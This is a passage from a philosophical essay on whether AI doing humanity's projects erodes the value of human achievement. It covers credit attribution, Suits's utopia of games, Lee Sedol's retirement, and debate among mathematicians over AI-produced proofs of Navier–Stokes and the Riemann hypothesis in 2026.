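The AI does not simply receive the credit that its user loses. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers to imagine writing a document with a partner at a large technology company. They randomly told some participants that the partner was a colleague and others that it was an AI system, and varied what the partner contributed, how much, and on whose initiative. Participants consistently gave the AI less credit than the colleague for the same contribution. Together, the two studies suggest that some credit disappears when AI is involved,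 roughly as one would expect from Danaher and Nyholm's gap. But the studies used different tasks and scales, so their results can't simply be added together.

People also rate AI users lower when they judge real work. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers acted as managers and ranked other workers' profiles. Accuracy mattered most, but a profile that was 10 percentage points less accurate could still rank higher if the worker had relied less on AI. The workers doing the ranking had just been judged for using AI themselves. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) links such reactions to a common belief that rewards should match personal effort.

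This is weaker evidence about achievement than it looks, because an employer also has reason to prefer the unaided worker for their skill. Someone who scores 80% alone has shown more skill than someone who scores 90% by accepting whatever the AI suggests. It may also matter how visible a person's decisions are. In *Generative AI in creative education*, evaluators scored art students who used AI about 1.0 to 1.3 points lower for authorship than comparable students who did not. According to the study, AI may not have caused the difference, and evaluators may simply have found it harder to see which decisions the students had made.

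In one condition of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to do so by hacking into banks. Participants gave the person an average causal rating of 92 for the harm and the AI only 25. If people judged good results the same way, someone who told an AI to find a cure for malaria and did nothing else would get little of the credit. But people may judge that case differently, since the study also suggests that they use different principles for humans and for AI.

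### Does AI achieve anything itself?

If the achievement isn't ours, it may not be the AI's either. Karlan argued in 2023 that AlphaGo probably achieves nothing when it plays Go. Learning the game was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, since it can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. Karlan also thinks that competently causing something requires acting for reasons, and AlphaGo seems to lack the beliefs and desires an agent needs to do that. He added in a footnote that he saw no reason in principle why a more complicated AI could not be an agent.

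Karlan's case rests mainly on agency, because the point about ease is weaker. Heifetz played Paganini without strain, and it was still an achievement. The safer version of step 1 requires only that people in general would find the task hard or probably fail at it. Beating Lee Sedol was hard enough by that standard, and AlphaGo didn't do it by luck.

The agents of 2026 are harder to dismiss on this ground than AlphaGo was. They can pursue a goal through many steps, find their own mistakes, and drop an approach that isn't working. An agent that abandons a line of proof because it has found a counterexample is at least behaving as if it responded to reasons. The physicist's coding agent fixed many bugs by itself. But according to *Physics Is All You Need?*, it differed from a graduate student mainly because it lacked "explanatory agency", the capacity to ask unprompted whether the whole approach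 is right and to defend the answer.

That finding covers one agent on one project, and a better agent might well pass. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving an AI system substantive scientific credit if there is evidence that it produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without the system. A system could meet this standard whether or not it has beliefs or experiences.

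Many people are willing to say that companies achieve things. *Tragic Choices* reports a suggestion by the philosopher Christian List that some AI systems resemble group agents, such as companies, and can bear a form of responsibility. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a company acts through people who understand what they are doing and care whether it works, and it is uncertain whether anything in an AI system understands or cares in this way.

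Whether an AI can achieve something is a separate question from whether its achievement has value. An AI that solves a hard problem through skill might be an achiever in Bradford's purely descriptive sense, even if its achievement had no value beyond that of the product. On Dunkle's and Portmore's accounts, achieving something makes the achiever's life go better, so it would have no value for an AI that had no life that could go well or badly. On Bradford's account, the value depends on whether the AI really exercises reason and will. She also requires effort, so an AI that found everything easy would achieve nothing, however much it discovered.

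But suppose future AI systems do have minds and find some problems hard. On Bradford's or Hirji's view, a difficult proof would then add about as much value to the world if an AI found it as if a person did. The conclusion of the loss argument may then be false, because the value would still exist, though it would belong to the AI.

Even if AI can achieve things, humans would still have lost something if they didn't do these things themselves. A chemist whose rival makes the discovery she was working towards can agree that the world is no worse off and still be sorry that she didn't make it. She could feel this whether the rival was a person or a machine, and even if the rival's achievement was worth as much as hers would have been. The loss argument is strongest if nothing AI does counts as an achievement. If some of it does, the argument has to rest on what is good for humans in particular,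 or on Knutzen's idea that people have a project of their own to finish.

### AI as humanity's heir

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He expected them to outgrow their makers, as children do, and thought people could take pride in that. If he is right, AI's achievements would stay in the human family, and an AI that completed physics would belong to the next generation of runners in Knutzen's relay.

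An AI would not have to be humanity's biological child for people to take pride in its achievements. Parents love adopted children, and teachers are often proud of students who carry on their work. If an AI had a mind, had learned from humans and cared about the things they cared about, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should matter.

AI systems may not be like that. A machine with no experiences could preserve every book and complete every science with no one there to appreciate the results, and leaving the future to it would not be like leaving a house to a daughter. A machine with a mind might still want things that people would find pointless. Children may disappoint their parents too, but their shared human nature makes some common ground almost certain, and nobody can yet say the same about AI.

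The timing also differs. Children usually take over because their parents grow old and die, whereas AI would complete the work while people are still alive and many of them would like to go on doing science. An heir who takes over the family business while the owners are healthy and keen to work has pushed them out, even if the business then does better. Moravec's idea is therefore more comforting if humanity has died out than if people live on with little to do.

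Step 4 would hold even if AI were a perfect heir. Parents can be glad of what their children do and take credit for raising them well, but the achievements belong to the children. If AI systems are humanity's children, people are in the position of Richard Williams watching his daughters play tennis.

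## What people could still achieve once AI is better at everything

According to step 5 of the loss argument, nothing else makes up for the achievement value lost when AI completes humanity's projects. A natural reply is that people would find other difficult things to do, like the climber who takes up the violin. Philosophers have developed this reply furthest for games, in which people do difficult things that nobody needs them to do.

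### A utopia of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply whatever anyone asks for, so no one has to do one thing in order to get another. He concluded that people there would spend their time playing games, and that game-playing is therefore the ideal of human existence. This "Utopian thesis" has many supporters and detractors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Sport*.

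Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. Someone who walks to work because her car has broken down also uses an inefficient method, but she isn't playing a game, since she would rather drive.

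By this definition, mountaineering is a game because climbers accept a rule against helicopters. In Suits's utopia, almost everything else that takes effort is a game too. One of his characters could order houses telepathically, but he builds them by carpentry because that takes more skill.

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, point out a contradiction in Suits's account that had gone unnoticed for 43 years. Suits defined an inefficient method as one that uses more than it needs of a *limited* resource. He included "limited" so that a man with time to spare who takes the longer way home would not count as playing a game. But nothing is limited in his utopia, so no method there is inefficient, and by his own definition nobody there can play games.

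Suits later argued that games create their own scarcities, as card games do by allowing only 52 cards. Erspamer and Ridge answer that this kind of scarcity never rules out a quicker way to win, since someone who slips an extra ace into his hand has not won. They suggest Hurka's revision, in which players accept the rules for the sake of the challenge, and a hole-in-one on a long hole is hard however rich the golfer is. Hurka's version also brings games closer to achievements, which is required for a reply to step 5.

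### Why a trivial goal can be worth pursuing

Hurka and Tasioulas (2006), in *Games and the Good*, differ on what makes games worth playing. Hurka thinks good games are difficult, and that difficult activities are good in themselves. He also thinks many successes that build toward one goal are worth more than the same number of unconnected successes. He illustrates this with an admittedly artificial scoring system. Each goal a person reaches is worth one point, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it.

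Suppose a chess player wins a game by capturing a rook and breaking up the pawns around her opponent's king, and each of these steps takes two manoeuvres. The four manoeuvres score 1 each, the two steps score 3 each, and the win scores 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would score only 7. If she carries out the same plan but loses through bad luck, she scores 10, because she doesn't get the 7 points for the win. These scores don't depend on whether checkmate is worth having.

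Hurka adds that loving a good thing for the property that makes it good is itself an additional good. Amateurs who play golf because it is hard have this good, which a professional who plays only for the money lacks. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, finds a similar perfectionism in Suits, who valued games partly for drawing out human capacities.

In his half of *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas argues that play, not achievement, is the main good that games offer. He may be right about casual games like charades. If he were right about all games, they could still make utopia a good place to live, but they would do less to replace the achievements people had lost.

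### Danaher's case for withdrawal

Danaher, who with Nyholm described the achievement gap, thinks people should welcome a life of games. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) starts from the claim that paid work is structurally bad, even though many people enjoy their jobs. Each person has good reason to take a job, but Danaher thinks the combined result is insecure employment, growing inequality, and bosses with arbitrary power over people's lives. His book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) also argues that a world without work could be a kind of utopia.

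But he thinks machines that could abolish dull jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. He had earlier hoped that people could keep up by becoming more machine-like. He now worries that the technology for this might not arrive in time, or might draw everyone back into work if it did. So he recommends leaving discovery and the relief of suffering to the machines and living for family, friends and games.

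Danaher thinks a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose, but the friendships, pain and hard-won skills within it can still be real. He also argues that a life of games suits craftspeople, because economic pressures distort their work. This is plausible for a cabinetmaker who has to rush a joint to meet a price. But part of a cabinetmaker's skill is making furniture that people can use, and a surgeon who operated only on dummies would be missing something even if her stitches were perfect.

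### A goal that matters

Skepticus, one of Suits's own characters, similarly objects that people like to build houses or do research "to some purpose, you know, not just for the hell of it" (quoted in Dietz (2023), *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*). The Grasshopper then suggests that many people in utopia may come to doubt whether their lives are worth living.

Hurka partly agrees with Skepticus. He compares winning a high-level chess tournament with an equally complex and difficult political campaign that frees a nation from oppression. The campaign has a better result, and he thinks the activity itself is also better because it brought about something good, so he thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. In Suits's utopia, people could go through all the procedures of medicine as a game, but if pressing a button would cure the patient anyway, they would not have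 the additional value of really curing someone. Hurka still thinks such a utopia could be better on balance than any world that needed doctors.

Dietz uses the word *contribution* for an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. If a man helps his nephew with homework that the boy would have finished just as quickly alone, the man has helped bring about a good result, but in an important sense he hasn't contributed anything. Dietz thinks contributions are an especially important part of a good life, and he describes three ways humanity could run out of chances to make them.

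- **Too easy.** The gods finally allow Sisyphus to leave his boulder at the top of the hill, where it will become part of a temple. But they also send Heracles, who could push it up without breaking a sweat. Sisyphus can push it anyway, but the temple no longer needs him to.
- **Too good.** Sisyphus becomes a gardener on an estate with no weeds and no room for another flower. Similarly, the better off people are, the harder it is to help them. Dietz cites evidence that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to people's reported satisfaction with life. On that pattern, an extra $500 a year does as much for someone living on $500 as an extra $50,000 does for someone living on $50,000.
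- **Too late.** Alexander the Great supposedly wept because he had no more worlds to conquer. Science might also run out of fundamental questions, and John Stuart Mill once tormented himself with the thought that composers would use up all the beautiful combinations of notes.

AI would make the first problem acute. The other two could arise even if people did everything themselves.

People could try to get back the work that machines take over by banning the machines, or by destroying the records of some discoveries so as to make them again. Sisyphus could likewise send Heracles away. Dietz thinks this would be futile even if it did no other harm. He proposes that the value of a person's contributions to her own life depends on the difference that all her actions make together. If Sisyphus sends Heracles away and then builds the temple himself, his actions together make no difference. If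 Athena sends Heracles away for Sisyphus's sake, Sisyphus does make a difference, but Dietz then considers what all the characters do together, and the temple is the same either way. Udell applies a similar thought to AI in *David Udell's Shortform*, a set of brief forum posts. If an AI has to avoid spoiling a discovery for people, they are not really pioneers when they make it.

This seems right about contributions, but contributions are only one kind of achievement. With Heracles gone, Sisyphus still has to push a heavy boulder up a steep hill, and that is at least as much of an achievement as doing it for sport. If a society kept AI out of a field of research, its researchers would be no more useful, but they would still have something difficult to do.

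### When even leisure is redundant

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a shallow version of the replacement problem, in which people have no jobs, from a deep version, in which much of their leisure loses its point too. People who exercise to keep fit could take a pill instead, and people who enjoy choosing their own clothes would know that an AI could choose better. Lederman (2025), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes Bostrom's most uncomfortable example, bringing up children. If a robot would never lose its temper with a child, a parent who sometimes does might have to admit that insisting on raising the child themselves was selfish.

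Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes. They could give themselves artificial ones, as players of a game do, by choosing goals they can reach only through their own efforts. Some purposes could also come from other people, who may want a particular person to do something and not just want it done.

This last possibility partly answers Dietz. Heracles can replace Sisyphus because the temple only needs a boulder. But a girl who wants her father at the school play will not accept a substitute, and an automatic birthday greeting doesn't make anyone feel remembered. Lederman also thinks that in small acts of care, the value of people helping each other might outweigh a robot's greater skill. People could therefore still make real contributions, though mostly to those who know them.

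In his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes the Culture, the galactic society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens are healthy, rich and free, and vast AIs called Minds run everything. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children seem to be the heroes of the first book, but Aslan defeats the White Witch, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without him. He asks whether people would prefer to remain the main characters if they could have everything the Culture offers without the Minds.

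Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's citizens cannot find a purpose in helping less fortunate societies when the Minds could do the work better and faster. He would either keep superintelligences out of the world where humans make their lives, or give human-level people a different emotional makeup. He would also like people to be able to grow gradually into Minds.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was simply stating his own intuitions, and another reader asked to go and live in the Culture. Hanson's objection has some force, since the thought experiment persuades only people who already share the preference. Hardly anyone has ever been a main character in the history of anything larger than a town. Most people could lose that status only as members of humanity, so Yudkowsky's complaint is mainly about humanity's place in history.

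### What Lee Sedol lost

The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him by four games to one. He said that even if he became the number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan considers three ways of understanding this complaint, and notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean professional Go.

**Being outdone.** Lee may have meant that no human can now be the best at Go. Karlan thinks being the best is worth little in itself. If the universe had only five Go players and they were all bad, one of them would be the greatest of all time, but that would hardly matter. If one superb player always narrowly beat another, nearly all the value would be in their games. Karlan also thinks machines don't belong in the comparison, since a fighter jet's speed doesn't make Usain Bolt any less of a sprinter.

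Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He observed that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. He also expects people to find most of their meaning in relationships, and thinks they could still spend years on a very difficult task that an AI could do better. Lederman quotes Amodei's remark that hunter-gatherers might have imagined that life would be meaningless without hunting.

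Amodei is right that being outperformed does not make an activity pointless. But in ordinary life, people are used to being outperformed but not to being unnecessary. An average nurse's patients still need her because the better nurses are busy elsewhere. If AI could be at every bedside, they would no longer need her.

AI might also make Go less of an achievement, because players could memorise moves that once took great skill to find. Karlan replies that most human skills are not close to their limit, so better training raises the standard, as it has in gymnastics.

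The evidence since then mostly supports him. Computers have been stronger than the best human chess players since soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of these accounts must be inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably did more to make chess popular than computers did, but machines have clearly not put people off playing.

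Minkyu Shin and three other researchers published an analysis in 2023 of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman AI to judge the moves. The quality of play improved after AlphaGo, and players tried new moves more often and with better results. Some of the improvement probably comes from memorising, since professionals study the openings AI programs play most often. The number of Go players in Japan has kept falling since AlphaGo, but it had already been falling for decades.

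Computers have also let top chess players prepare openings so thoroughly that some find the classical game stale. Magnus Carlsen, who gave up his world title in 2023 because he had lost the motivation to defend it, promotes a variant that shuffles the starting position to make such preparation useless. This fits Karlan's observation that when one kind of achievement goes stale, people look for a similar one.

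Karlan takes most seriously the possibility that AI will displace people. Before AlphaFold, working out the shape of a protein took ingenuity and experience. The skill could still be worth having for its own sake, but universities paid for it because it was useful, and they may not keep paying people to practise it as a game. Some people may also leave a field because they feel as Lee did, regardless of what philosophers say about its value.

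Karlan's main worry is that people who could afford the best AI training would crowd out everyone else in competitive fields, where achievement depends on doing better than others. He compares this with motor racing, where young drivers need a lot of money to advance. He expected powerful Go programs to remain out of most people's reach, but KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human on an ordinary gaming computer. His worry is more convincing for science, where the strongest systems are expensive and companies can decide who uses them.

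### Discovery, service and grief

Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, grew up thinking of discovery as one of the great prizes of life. In his essay, he describes the dread he has felt about once a week since the release of ChatGPT and asks whether it is well founded.

Lederman first considers the loss of discovery. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 to find that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier, and he was devastated. Lederman used to think that being first mattered, but he has changed his mind. He argues that if an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse. He concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the joy and understanding it gives the discoverer.

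The example shows less than he thinks. It shows that being first is unimportant, but not that making the discovery yourself is unimportant, because the alien never told Fleming about penicillin and he still found it for himself. People in an AI-run future would be more like someone who had read the alien's paper.

Lederman thinks service, meaning work that meets other people's needs, is good in itself and its disappearance would be a real loss. But he thinks pessimists forget how bad most jobs are, and that other goods would more than compensate. These include love and friendship, works of art better than any human could make, and the lifelong task of shaping one's own character. They also include games, which he prefers to call "artificial projects" because he counts things like skiing the last stretch to the South Pole.

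Most of these goods are not achievements, so they do not bear on step 5. The exceptions are artificial projects and shaping one's character. Lederman doubts that such projects would console him. He learned to produce knowledge, and expects he would feel as Lee did if a machine became the best at philosophy.

Lederman compares his feeling to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The villagers had many words for chestnuts, which they once depended on, and a separate name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up and no longer speak the dialect. The loss is sad, but even the old people don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks it can be reasonable to grieve for something even if the world is better without it.

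### Individual lives and humanity's record

Step 5 is doubtful as a claim about individual lives. On Bradford's theory, success in a demanding game would be as valuable an achievement as a discovery, and on Hurka's it would lack only the extra value of reaching a good goal. Many more people would also have time to pursue such achievements.

An invented example using scores like Hurka's shows that the total value of human achievement would depend on how many people take up difficult activities. Suppose that in a group of 100 people today, 2 make discoveries worth 25 points each, 17 for difficulty and 8 for having a good goal. The other 98 have modest achievements worth 5 points each, so the total is 540. After AI has taken over, some of the 100 devote themselves to demanding games worth 17 points each, and the others' achievements are worth only 2 points each. The total rises to 950 if half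 of the group choose demanding games but falls to 500 if only a fifth do. It exceeds the original 540 if at least 23 people do. Nobody knows how many people would choose demanding games if nothing obliged them to.

Even in the better case, nobody gets 25 points. People's contributions would also become smaller, since they could still matter to their friends and families but could no longer help cure diseases. People who had built their lives around something that AI took over would have the hardest time replacing it. Lee did find a replacement, however, and has designed board games since he retired, as Suits urged people to do in preparation for utopia.

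Losses to humanity's record of achievement are harder to make up for. People could keep setting sporting records. They could also keep writing novels and symphonies, since on Knutzen's view art has no goal that AI could reach first. But no game has the progress-value of science, so if it matters that people make scientific progress themselves, other achievements cannot replace it.

If AI makes discoveries that people would eventually have made themselves, only the generations who would have made them lose that chance. Suppose people finish physics themselves in 2400 in one future, and AI finishes it in 2040 in another. Someone born in 2500 has no physics left to discover in either future, and would have to turn to games, art and other people. The futures differ in the lives of the people who would have done physics between 2040 and 2400, and in the history that everyone born later inherits.

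## Science and mathematics: results, understanding and discovery

The loss argument should be strongest in science, because science has a goal that people might have reached themselves and that no game can replace. We can now test it on real events, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics less than eleven weeks apart.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

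The nineteenth-century Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalized sense. But nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the answer.

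On 8 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that singularities can occur in solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up without bound, while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's staff had started work a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI program to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about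 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 100 billion words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take more than 3,000 years. So no human followed the work as it developed, though OpenAI's staff decided which problems to try, when to drop the others and which ideas to spread.

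The method relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed without AI, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each of them a well-behaved solution, and combine the layers into a new solution that has a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize, so the remaining hurdle was to make it smooth.

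Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced that they had done this for the Euler equations. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had found out about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

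On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to an October post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

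The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that certain numbers, the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the primes, all lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size never strays far from its expected value. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to about 67%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

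On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had found a way to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". To deal with numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For numbers up to a million, that means a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

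He released no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The developers of Lean and of Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks, none of which required anyone to follow the argument. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several checking programs confirmed the logic.

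| Result | Who directed the work | Who checked it | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved the agents around and spread promising ideas | Lean, using a version that another AI model wrote | Experts knew the strategy it built on, but had to study the new part |
| October manuscripts | OpenAI's staff chose the problems and mostly left the rest to the model | Lean for about 45%, readers for the others | Different specialists for different papers, if anyone |
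| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude found much of the proof | Lean, several other checking programs and the people who ran them | Probably nobody in full at first |

A result like these can bring four goods: people know the truth, they understand why it is true, someone has discovered it, and there is a community that could do such work again. AI does not affect all four in the same way.

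### Knowing the truth

Knowing the truth is still good when AI discovers it, and AI can help us know it sooner. How much people gain depends on what they believed before. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody thought the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity, so the result that they do have one overturned expert opinion. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved. But Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that they had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without the "if".

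In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that anyone who believes mathematical truths exist independently of human minds should welcome a machine that can find and confirm them. He says understanding is in some sense a luxury, since nature is full of things people don't fully understand.

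A group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics in September to protect their profession from AI. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the hypothesis's value lies in how it guided large areas of mathematics, and complains that the AI proof does not advance understanding in the same way. The association also wrote, before the Lean developers had finished their checks, that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The checks answered that objection, but not the complaint about understanding.

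### Why nobody can understand for you

The American mathematician William Thurston argued in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet a quota of theorems. He recalled that early in his career he had assumed other mathematicians wanted answers, but found that they wanted personal understanding even more.

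The philosopher Duncan Pritchard treats understanding as a cognitive achievement, a success that comes from one's own ability, whereas a person can get knowledge almost entirely from someone else. In his example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son so. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

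The Lean certificate puts most mathematicians in a position like the boy's, or a slightly worse one, since they learn from it that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why. An AI could also explain the proof, perhaps better than any human teacher, but each reader would still have to see for herself how the steps fit together. Pritchard's point is less convincing when the explanation is easy. If somebody tells you that the road is wet because a pipe burst, you understand at once, but only because you already know what burst pipes do. Nobody has that background for a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so understanding it will take a lot of work.

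If Pritchard is right, a person who comes to understand an AI's proof has achieved something the AI did not do for her. This limits the loss argument. AI can make human understanding unnecessary for finding out what is true, but it can't complete the project of understanding nature or mathematics on our behalf, unless that project only meant having a correct theory written down.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's last theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and found a simple pattern that holds for all powers. He got nowhere with the theorem, but when his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. He did not know that Euler had proved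 the case for cubes more than 200 years earlier. Like Fleming in Lederman's example, he lost nothing by not being first, and an AI's proof would have made a difference only if he had looked it up.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, partly because he thinks writing a proof is an irreplaceable step in understanding it. He thinks reading and digesting AI's proofs would be a poor substitute, and gives the example of the Jacobian conjecture, which an AI model disproved for three or more dimensions in 2026. The counterexample is easy to check by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, published a "digestion" of the counterexample, and disclosed that the digestion also reported AI-generated thoughts.

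Weinreich compares this to a chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He is sure to win one game or draw both, but a win means nothing. The comparison fits a mathematician who only passes on what one AI says about another's proof. But a novice who studied the two games could learn a lot of chess, and someone who works through Tao's digestion can likewise understand the counterexample, whoever thought of the explanation.

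### Solving problems or understanding them

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that AI companies want to solve famous problems, whereas mathematicians solve problems mainly as a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the medallists feared mass-produced AI proofs would endanger the human culture that depends on proofs. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

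Tao was among the 25, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. His *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) explains how people could solve problems without understanding them. Mathematicians' goals include solving problems, building theories, training students and making beautiful things. Historically, progress on one goal usually meant progress on the others, because a hard problem would produce a new technique, then a group of people who used it, then textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore judge their work by the problems they solved. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If companies pursue solutions for their own sake, they can get solutions without progress on the other goals.

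Tao divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone has to produce a proof, verify it, explain it clearly, persuade other mathematicians to absorb it, and finally work it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two enormously, and not only for famous problems. In a test that Tao cites, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and at least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them, for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. The last two stages are slow because they depend on many people making up their minds. Tao considers the final stage the most valuable, and thinks a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

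He also warns that AI could explain proofs too smoothly. Human authors tend to show what they found difficult, for example through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy might teach them less.

Nguyen replies that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He is right that understanding a large result usually means that many people understand parts of it. But whoever wrote each part of the classification understood that part. There may have been parts of the Riemann proof that no one understood when Alpöge released it. That should change, and it may be changing quickly. According to Plus Maths' *Jack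 Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear a talk about the proof.

Nguyen also compares mathematics to finding longitude at sea. This was once a great scientific challenge, but a satellite receiver now does it in a moment, and nobody mourns the old methods. The comparison works for results that people want for practical use, as sailors wanted to know where they were. It works less well for questions like the Riemann hypothesis, which few people needed to answer for practical reasons.

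In a second reply in Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results but finds the declaration a little hypocritical. Universities and journals have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Doğan thinks it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing extremely well in it.

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it, because he doesn't accept that understanding is the main goal for everyone. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding to solve problems. He thinks having both kinds has been good for the subject, and he didn't want to tell many colleagues their temperament was wrong.

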